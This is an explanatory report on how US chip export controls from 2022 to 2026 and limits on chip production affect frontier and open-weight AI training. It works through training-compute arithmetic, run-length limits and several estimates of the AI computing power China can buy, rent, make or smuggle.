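# How chip export controls and production limits affect frontier and open-source AI training

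## What chip controls and production limits restrict

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful ones, mainly to hold back AI development in China. Such rules, called export controls, forbid the sale, transfer or remote use of listed goods, or require a licence for it. Factory capacity also limits how many chips can be made each year, and some people want governments to stop production altogether.

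These limits can make AI models smaller or delay them, but only indirectly. If customs officers hold a shipment of chips at a port, the firm that ordered them may still train its model on chips it already owns, on chips it rents in another country, or with a method that needs fewer chips.

### What goes into an AI chip, and who makes it

In an AI chip, the processor does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and feed them to the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a single base, with wiring dense enough to carry terabytes of data a second. A processor without enough HBM is idle much of the time because it is waiting for data, so a shortage of memory or packaging reduces the supply of finished chips, as a shortage of processors does.

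Very few firms can do any of this. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips but owns no factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the processors and does most of the advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to print the finest circuits. Each machine costs over $100 million, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

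China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was due to receive its first EUV machine in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC therefore makes processors for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, on older equipment that produces more waste and fewer chips. The US Commerce Secretary forecast an output of 200,000 chips for 2025. AI Frontiers reported that, as of mid-2025, Huawei and its suppliers also bought or smuggled most of their high-bandwidth memory from abroad, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT lacked the best tools too.

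A few chips are not enough for a large training run. By 2025, the largest developers had passed 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting arithmetic) in a single run. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a run achieved 40% of that speed, a share engineers call utilisation, one H100 would need almost 8,000 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 H100s. The chips must exchange results constantly, so such runs usually take place in dedicated data centres.

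### Counting in H100-equivalents

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of an H100. This measure leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same rated speed as the H100, but it has about three-quarters more memory. The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, but it moves data to and from memory faster than an H100 does. The H20's low score is roughly fair for training, which is heavy on arithmetic. For inference, the work of running a finished model to produce answers, the score often understates the chip's usefulness because memory is the bottleneck.

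The H100e unit also leaves out software. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that the H200 has more mature software than Huawei's Ascend chips and better networking across large clusters, though the gap narrows where engineers have closely tuned a system. A thousand H100e of Ascends will therefore probably do less training than a thousand H100s, a difference that totals combining the two don't show.

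### Four kinds of limit, four delays

A ban on selling finished chips takes effect faster than other limits on physical goods. A buyer typically needs six to twelve months to procure and install chips, then another six to eighteen months to develop, train and refine a model on them. A ban therefore affects new models after a year or two. It affects inference sooner, because a shortage of chips limits a company as soon as users arrive.

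Bans on chipmaking tools take much longer to have an effect, because they work by keeping a country from building its own supply. The block on EUV tools began in 2019 and was clearly slowing SMIC by about 2023. At that pace, tool controls imposed in 2025 would start to reduce Chinese chip output in the late 2020s and affect AI models around 2030. Bans on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably fall somewhere in between, since a chip designer with a working processor still needs memory for it. These are one specialist's rough estimates, and nobody has measured the lags directly.

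According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), the value of the whole policy depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. If it arrives by 2029, a ban on chipmaking tools imposed in 2025 comes too late to affect it. Over a longer period, the tool ban may matter more than the chip ban, but China also gains time to build its own tools.

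Limits on remote use restrict the renting of chips, which lets a Chinese company use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. The customer loses the computing power as soon as the service stops, since nothing has to be shipped or installed, and the only remaining delay is the time it takes to develop a model. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo pointed out that a customer might evade the limits by splitting one job across ten clusters, so regulators would have to set their threshold at about a tenth of the size of the run they want to catch. A firm that loses its rented chips may also go back to buying or smuggling hardware.

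Unlike all of these, production limits affect everyone. No government has deliberately capped AI chip production, so the existing limits come from factory capacity, shortages of memory and packaging, or tools that a chipmaker cannot get. These limits are slow to lift. For example, TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A production limit reduces the supply of new chips but not the number already installed, so how long it delays developers depends on how many chips are installed and how fast they had expected that number to grow.

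### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips, equipment for making advanced chips, and goods for supercomputers. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. The chip restrictions applied to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its restricted chips and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals for AI training.

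A year later the Bureau closed that gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the link-speed test and judged chips on processing performance. This restricted the A800, the H800 and some consumer graphics cards, but the H20 was slow enough to remain legal. The rule also required a licence for sales to the foreign offices and subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. The Bureau reminded firms of this requirement two and a half years later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

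In December 2024 the Bureau turned to the supply chain, restricting sales of HBM to China and controlling more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The title of its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) indicates that it also extended its controls to more foreign goods made with American technology.

The most ambitious rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. It sorted countries into tiers. According to GZERO Media (2025), companies from the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, countries under an American arms embargo could not buy powerful chips, and everyone else faced an annual cap. The rule also controlled the parameters of certain advanced closed models, but not those of openly published models. In May 2025 the Trump administration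 announced that it would not enforce the rule. Many accounts treat this as the rule's end, but its text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In July the department said it would grant licences for those sales after all.

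The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls from 15 January 2026. Officials now consider applications to export the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, where previously they presumed a refusal. To qualify, a chip must stay below ceilings on both processing performance and memory bandwidth, which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed. The seller must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

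The easier treatment covers chips going to China itself, but chips for a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Singapore, still face a presumption of refusal.

The latest rule tightens the controls further by covering rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or under 3% of the 29,000 in the example above. The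 rule counts linked data centres together, which partly addresses the concern about splitting jobs between them.

The same rule formally deletes most of the diffusion rule and requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that resellers there may divert them. Users with American headquarters are exempt, so American cloud companies can keep filling data centres in Malaysia. The rule's stated purpose is to keep companies from "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Every Chinese model released up to December 2026 was therefore developed while large-scale renting abroad was still possible.

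### China's refusals

Even when the United States allows a chip to be sold to China, Chinese authorities may block the purchase. When the United States allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it. The H200 met similar resistance. Brookings reported that, as of mid-May 2026, Chinese companies had bought no H200s, although the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese companies as customers.

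Most explanations for China's restrictions on importing American chips concern industrial policy. Chinese regulators want their own chipmakers to have customers, and after the H20 affair they have good reason to doubt that any US permission to export chips will last. Brookings also argues that Chinese firms can manage with domestic chips, but this is harder to reconcile with how eager those firms are to buy Nvidia's. Tang and Tran describe a softer policy in early 2026, when regulators reportedly approved some imports on the condition that buyers also bought a minimum share of domestic chips.

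Some H200s did get through. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000, though the United States had cleared up to 100,000 for each (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval. The chips can wait there because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the January rule applies, while Chinese customs law treats it as outside the mainland.

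On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales there at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, that comes to $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the count, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes to two unnamed people, is too high. Known deliveries to the mainland total tens of thousands of chips, out of about a million permitted.

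The effects of American export controls are harder to measure in late 2026 because the Chinese government is now partly responsible for Chinese laboratories' shortage of Nvidia chips. In 2023, a laboratory could reasonably blame such a shortage on the United States.

### Two meanings of "open source"

In questions about whether chip limits slow open-source AI, "open-source" can mean different things. Brookings calls China's major models open source because anyone can download them. Such models are more exactly called open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters, whatever hardware it used. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that publish theirs, train in large data centres and compete for the same chips as closed laboratories, so a sales ban affects them just as it would if they kept their models secret.

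Other projects are open in how they work as well as in what they release. Volunteers, academics and small firms train on commodity hardware, meaning consumer graphics cards and small rented or university clusters, and sometimes connect machines in many places over the internet. A ban on selling H200s to China does not affect a student in Germany with a gaming card, but a worldwide shortage of chips or memory might, by making it more expensive to buy or rent hardware.

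The two groups are connected, however, because many small projects adapt an open-weight model when they can't afford to train one from scratch. A limit that slowed DeepSeek would leave these projects with a weaker starting model or a longer wait for a new one, even if they had no trouble buying chips themselves.

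## How chip supply sets the size of a training run

Training compute, the total arithmetic in a training run, is the product of four numbers:

*training compute = chips used × speed per chip × utilisation × time*

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100e for 90 days. Each H100e can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

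Real runs fit the formula fairly well. Meta used 16,384 H100s and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 67 days. Meta needed up to 90 days, which implies utilisation of about 30%, within the 20% to 60% range usual for language-model training.

Chip limits leave a developer with fewer chips or slower ones. Raising utilisation can make up little of the loss, since going from 40% to 60% would increase computation by a factor of only 1.5. Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed, but major laboratories already train this way, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The remaining options are to train for longer or to take chips from other work.

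### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

A simple model separates the chips already installed from those still to come:

*next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + new chips*

*chips in one run = stock × the developer's share of it × the run's share of the developer's chips*

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. That was three times the total of a year earlier, so about 13 million were new that year. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if they take six, about 12 million were. OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the running stock. If it put a quarter of that compute into one 90-day run, a share assumed here for illustration, the run would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

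Retiring old chips barely affects the total stock while it is growing this fast. When a stock triples every year, chips sold in the last two years make up almost 90% of it. Nvidia's installed computing power has grown more slowly over the longer run, about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Even so, Epoch AI found that a chip generation and all earlier ones together tend to fall below half of the total about four years after that generation is introduced.

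The table starts from 20 million H100e sold and does not subtract retired chips. It assumes that without limits the stock would grow 2.6-fold a year, the latest annual growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports.

| Limit | New chips each year | World stock after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rising steeply | 52 million | about 350 million |
| Sales ban on one country | The same worldwide, far fewer for that country | 52 million | about 350 million |
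| Cap at the 2025 level | 13 million | 33 million | 60 million |
| Complete halt | None | 20 million | 20 million |

The first row is probably too high by the third year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts it can keep growing at its recent rate unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If growth would have slowed even without a cap, the cap makes less difference than the table suggests.

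A sales ban mostly changes who has the chips. When chips are scarce, the seller can find another buyer, so the banned country's rivals may get more of them. The banned country keeps its existing chips and adds whatever its factories make and its smugglers bring in. The size of its largest training run then depends heavily on how it divides that stock among developers. A country with 2 million H100e that gives half to one developer can support as large a run as a country that splits 10 million evenly among ten. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that China's total computing power matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of it.

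Under a cap on output, the stock of chips keeps growing, and how fast computing power grows depends on what the cap limits. If governments limited the number of chips but let each chip get faster, computing power would grow faster than the table shows. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a long-run improvement of 38% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the stock would reach almost 100 million H100e after three years instead of 60 million.

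The largest developers could also escape a cap for a while by outbidding other users. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the total in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% between them. If their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Smaller companies and anyone who rents by the hour would be affected first. Even without a cap, rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch suspects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases were the main cause.

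Even a complete halt would take a few months to have an effect. Between 4 and 8 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, so the working stock would have kept growing by a quarter to two-thirds as operators installed them. After that, it could only shrink as chips were retired. Two-thirds of the chips in a stock that has just tripled are less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly six years, few would retire for several years, and then two-thirds of the stock would retire in the sixth year. In practice, chips fail at different ages, and their useful life is in dispute. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that it is significantly longer than many critics claim. Owners would presumably also keep old chips longer in a halt, since many replace working chips only because better ones have come out.

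### A developer whose supply stops

A developer with 400,000 H100e, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2024, might use 25% of them for its largest run. If that run lasts 90 days, it is the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run worked out above. If the developer could then get no more chips, it could still quadruple training compute by moving the other 300,000 onto the run, and double that by training for 180 days. Together, these changes multiply compute by eight, or three doublings, for a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

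A rival whose chip stock doubles every year can train a run of the same size in three years without changing how it divides its chips or how long it trains. This takes a little over two years if its stock grows 2.6-fold a year, and eighteen months at OpenAI's recent pace of about fourfold. The developer without new chips can make this jump only once, and the rival can also make it at any time, after which the rival's run would again be eight times as large.

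The jump also leaves the developer with no chips to serve users for six months, so most of its income stops. Its researchers can't run the experiments they need to find better training methods for the next model either. To stay in business, a company would more likely raise the run's share of its chips to 50% and train for 50% longer. That would triple the run's compute, an increase that a rival doubling its compute every year would take about nineteen months to match.

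A large developer may be unable to use every chip in one training run, because its chips are seldom all in one place. Anthropic, for example, had at least a million H100e at the end of 2025, but only about 500,000 were on its main campus in Indiana. A run using all its chips would have had to link distant sites.

### How long a run can usefully last

A developer can't make up for missing chips by training for years, because a competitor that starts later will have better chips and better methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a small calculation. Suppose a developer must finish by a deadline *T*, has a fixed budget, and buys its chips at the start, *S*. If the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, then

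*FLOP per dollar by the deadline = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)*

where *H₀* is the speed a dollar buys at time zero. Waiting a little longer raises the speed by a proportion *g* but uses up a proportion 1/(*T* − *S*) of the remaining time. The best start is where these balance, which gives a run of length 1/*g*.

If only chips improve, at *g* = 0.28 a year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. When Sevilla and colleagues added improving methods (0.54), it fell to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets (1.03) as well cut it to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer buys new chips during the run. The developer then has no reason to wait for a bigger budget but may still be stuck with the training method it chose at the start, and the best length is 10.2 months.

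Epoch AI later updated the inputs to assume that methods improve about threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold a year per dollar, which puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The largest language-model runs have grown longer by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. The factor of eight shrinks as runs get longer, because a developer whose runs already last eight months when its chip supply stops can't usefully double them and has only the factor of four from moving chips.

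A supply cutoff slightly relaxes the limit on run length. A developer that can't buy better chips has no reason to delay except to wait for better methods, and in the same formula that lengthens the best run from 8.6 months to about 11. But most of the benefit comes early. To double a run from 90 to 180 days without moving the deadline, the developer must start 90 days sooner, with methods that are about 1.3 times less efficient. The extra time is then worth a factor of about 1.5 instead of two, which reduces the factor of eight to about six. Extending the run to 11 months would add only another sixth.

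*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written by a student in a mentorship programme with Epoch, tested the theory on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, which was then 5.4 months. But developers did not seem to choose run lengths as the theory describes. On average they used a chip type more than two and a half years old, at about twice the cost per unit of computing, and they could usually have got more computing for their money by training longer. New chips also arrive in jumps every year or two, so waiting a month usually doesn't bring a better chip. In a reply, an Epoch researcher accepted that developers mostly weigh a better model against a later release, but still expected a ceiling of about a year.

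That seems right to me as a ceiling, and too generous as a forecast of what developers will do.

### Why slower chips cost more than their number suggests

If a ban limits a developer to chips a third as fast as an H100, the developer needs more than 300,000 of them to replace 100,000 H100s, because the chips must keep combining their results. Splitting the same work among three times as many chips gives each less to calculate between exchanges, so each spends more of its time waiting and utilisation falls. Faster links help, but no developer can keep splitting a run into smaller pieces without lowering utilisation.

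Larger clusters also break down more often. Meta had a failure about every three hours while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and a cluster of 300,000 every ten minutes. Good engineering prevents much of the lost time, and failures reduced Meta's utilisation by only about 1%. But this takes practice. Sevilla and colleagues point out that on an earlier model, OPT, Meta's engineers could not keep 128 machines training for more than a day or two at a time.

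Older chips need more electricity for the same work. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, equipment four years behind needs about 3.2 times the power. The largest system in their data, xAI's Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. A system half that size would need about 150 megawatts, and matching its performance with equipment four years behind would take about 480. A country with plenty of cheap electricity can more easily supply the extra power.

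### The argument that a ban is only a tax

The developer in the example above gets no new chips, but some critics of export controls object that this never happens. Economists often treat a ban as a large tax, which makes a good more expensive without keeping it from people who badly want it. If a chip earns more in China than elsewhere, someone will smuggle it there, or put it in a third country and rent it out. Western governments have similarly not kept Russian oil off the market. On this view, chips end up wherever they earn the most after the costs of power and evasion, and a country gains more from using AI well than from controlling where the chips are.

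During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on CoCom's lessons, concludes that the Soviet Union still got key technologies, and that the controls grew over time in ways that weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. It considers the present controls on China similarly porous.

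Defenders of the controls reply that AI chips are much easier to restrict than oil. Besides ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and Nvidia sells about 90% of data-centre GPUs. No oil producer has a comparable position, and a country can't replace lost chips by drilling elsewhere, as it might with oil. Renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them, because the customer has less control over the cluster and a foreign government can cut off access. Even leaky controls on oil had an effect, since Russia had to sell its oil for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world price in 2024 and 2025. The defenders don't expect to stop every chip, but want to keep away enough of them for long enough to matter.

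Future growth in China's chip industry won't help a Chinese developer who needs chips next year. But critics make a fair point about the 2030s when they answer that China will have built much more of its own chip industry in a decade, and that the oil industry was once concentrated too, under Standard Oil and later the "seven sisters".

In terms of the stock-and-flow model, the two sides disagree about whether export controls raise the price of chips or cap the number a developer can get. Suppose smuggling makes chips 50% more expensive and buyers can get as many as they can pay for. A developer with the same budget as its rival then gets two-thirds as many chips. If both budgets keep growing at the same rate, its stock settles at two-thirds of the rival's, and when stocks double every year, it stays seven months behind. If smugglers can bring in only a fixed number of chips, however much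 anyone pays, the developer falls further behind every year. The argument that controls act like a tax is therefore strongest for small quantities. Smugglers can move a few thousand chips through shell companies, but a developer at the frontier soon needs hundreds of thousands, and few sellers can supply that many.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on how many chips get through, and the records are poor. Erich Grunewald, who works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts there is enough data to model the inputs and outputs of chip controls well. For example, very little is known about which Chinese companies rent which chips, from whom, and how many.

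## Counts of the chips China can use

Several analysts have tried to count the chips despite the poor records. The fullest attempt is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million were in China, and Chinese companies rented the rest abroad.

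| How Chinese companies got the chips | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Known cases, scaled up |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Makers' reports |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data centres, scaled up |
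| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true total could be at either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so the range is too wide if their errors are independent. However, Zakaria is less certain than the range suggests, and is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

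Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count. Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts, and from late 2022 Nvidia sold special models only in China: about 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. The roughly 200,000 A100s that China bought before then are harder to count because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. The H20s make up nearly half of the legal total, even at their low H100e score. If each H20 counted as one H100e, as it arguably should for inference, legal purchases would total 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000.

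Chinese-made chips total 904,000 H100e. About 1.25 million Huawei Ascends account for 700,000 of that, while Alibaba's 470,000 chips account for only 70,000. The unit counts from the makers' own reports are fairly good, though several of the smaller firms' figures stop in mid-2025. The conversion to H100e is less certain because it assumes the makers' rated speeds are accurate.

The estimate of smuggled chips starts from a figure for 2024 by the think tank CNAS (2025), which extrapolated from known cases to a median of 140,000 chips. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range thousands of times to show how the results spread. The median was 240,000 H100e. After American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers, Zakaria raised the inputs, and the median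 rose to 312,000 H100e.

### The rented pool

The estimate for foreign projects is the largest part of the count and has the weakest support. Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The largest known project is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. A second simulation added up the sizes and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered projects. Zakaria also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

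A month later, King (2026) tried to set upper and lower limits in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Of the 20 million H100e sold, King subtracted the chips that went to China or to companies that don't rent them out, then those that cloud companies had set aside for the leading American laboratories. After further deductions, about 9 million were left for anyone to rent. That is the upper limit, which assumes Chinese companies rent all of them. Reported deals added up to a lower limit of 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that.

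It makes little difference to a large training run whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing, because the rented chips exchange results with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk suggests that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, prevents Chinese developers from using the chips for such runs. A reader of the article disagreed for the same reason, and thought Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a likelier obstacle. Of the chips China can use, the rented ones may be the best suited to training, since the clusters in Southeast Asia hold newer Nvidia chips than China can legally buy. They are also the most exposed to the American remote-access rule of November 2026.

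The same reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million in China, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

### Working back from demand

The day after Zakaria's article, the newsletter published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which also came to 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts had not shared their numbers until both had finished. Corvino counted work instead of chips, and the whole calculation fits on one line:

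*(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e*

Handling all of China's inference would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock. About 50,000 of these would serve companies that use models in their own software. Corvino reached that figure by estimating American use from OpenAI's disclosures and assuming that China's is 40% as large. Another 45,000 cover surveillance, military and industrial systems, which Corvino calls the least certain number of all. The roughly 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000. Dividing by 0.55 allows for the time that inference chips spend idle, such as at night.

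The 128,000 chips are a pool for training. Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised that figure by half to allow for suspected underreporting by Chinese laboratories, and assumed that each of about twenty organisations carries out a number of such runs. Including experiments and other kinds of model, the total came to 298 million chip-hours a year. Corvino assumed that the chips are used for training for only about four months of the year.

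The sum so far is 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the minimum needed to do the work. The last step divides this by 20%, Corvino's guess at the share of all Chinese chips, including those in transit, in reserve or still being installed, that are working at a given moment. The result is about 2.8 million H100e. It would be 5.6 million with a share of 10% and 1.9 million with 30%.

This step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle at night and training chips that are idle for eight months of the year. At an average moment, only about 271,000 H100e are working, with 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training if the 298 million chip-hours are spread over the year. If these working chips are 20% of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e, which is half of Corvino's total and less than Zakaria's count of chips in China alone. The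 two totals also cover different things, since Corvino describes a stock of purchased chips and more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented.

The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence. Corvino concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The method is also better at estimating how many chips China wants than how many it has. If AI use grew fivefold during 2026, the same calculation would imply that China had 11 million H100e by the end of the year, several times what anyone thinks it could obtain.

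### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz, uses two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate, by Juniewicz, starts from chips reported to have left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. The Supermicro case involves about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported about 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) that Nvidia could not find in the company's data centres. Juniewicz reduced the total because courts have tested few of the allegations and the missing Megaspeed chips may never have reached China. She then scaled the result up, assuming that reporters and investigators discover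 about a quarter of all diversion, a rate she based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the average number of chips each sells in a year, which gives a median of 700,000 chips. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, but the model's range for average sales per seller is much wider, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

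Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either estimate alone (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging can properly narrow a range when the errors are independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so the wider ranges of the separate estimates are safer to use.

Epoch and ChinaTalk disagree more about the types of chips than about the number. Epoch's median estimate is 466,000 chips, 23% more than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is 47% higher because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth roughly 2.5 H100e. The two estimates are not independent, since Epoch's market model and ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 both build on work by CNAS.

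Juniewicz provides a separate check using trade statistics in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole difference were AI chips, it would amount to between 130,000 and 180,000 H100e at the prices in the known cases, about a quarter of Epoch's median.

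Such gaps also have innocent causes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that China records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it sends them. If a server made in Malaysia is sold on through a third country, China records it as an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia doesn't record it as an export to China. Ordinary servers also share a customs code with AI servers. But the article found that in 2026 the servers in these records cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which only AI servers do. It puts the trade at $11 billion or more for 2026, and separately reports that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power use of xAI's Colossus, that is about a million chips. This count is well above Epoch's median but within its range, and it covers most of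 another year.

### The size of the gap

Epoch AI built an explorer to compare countries, using customs records and estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

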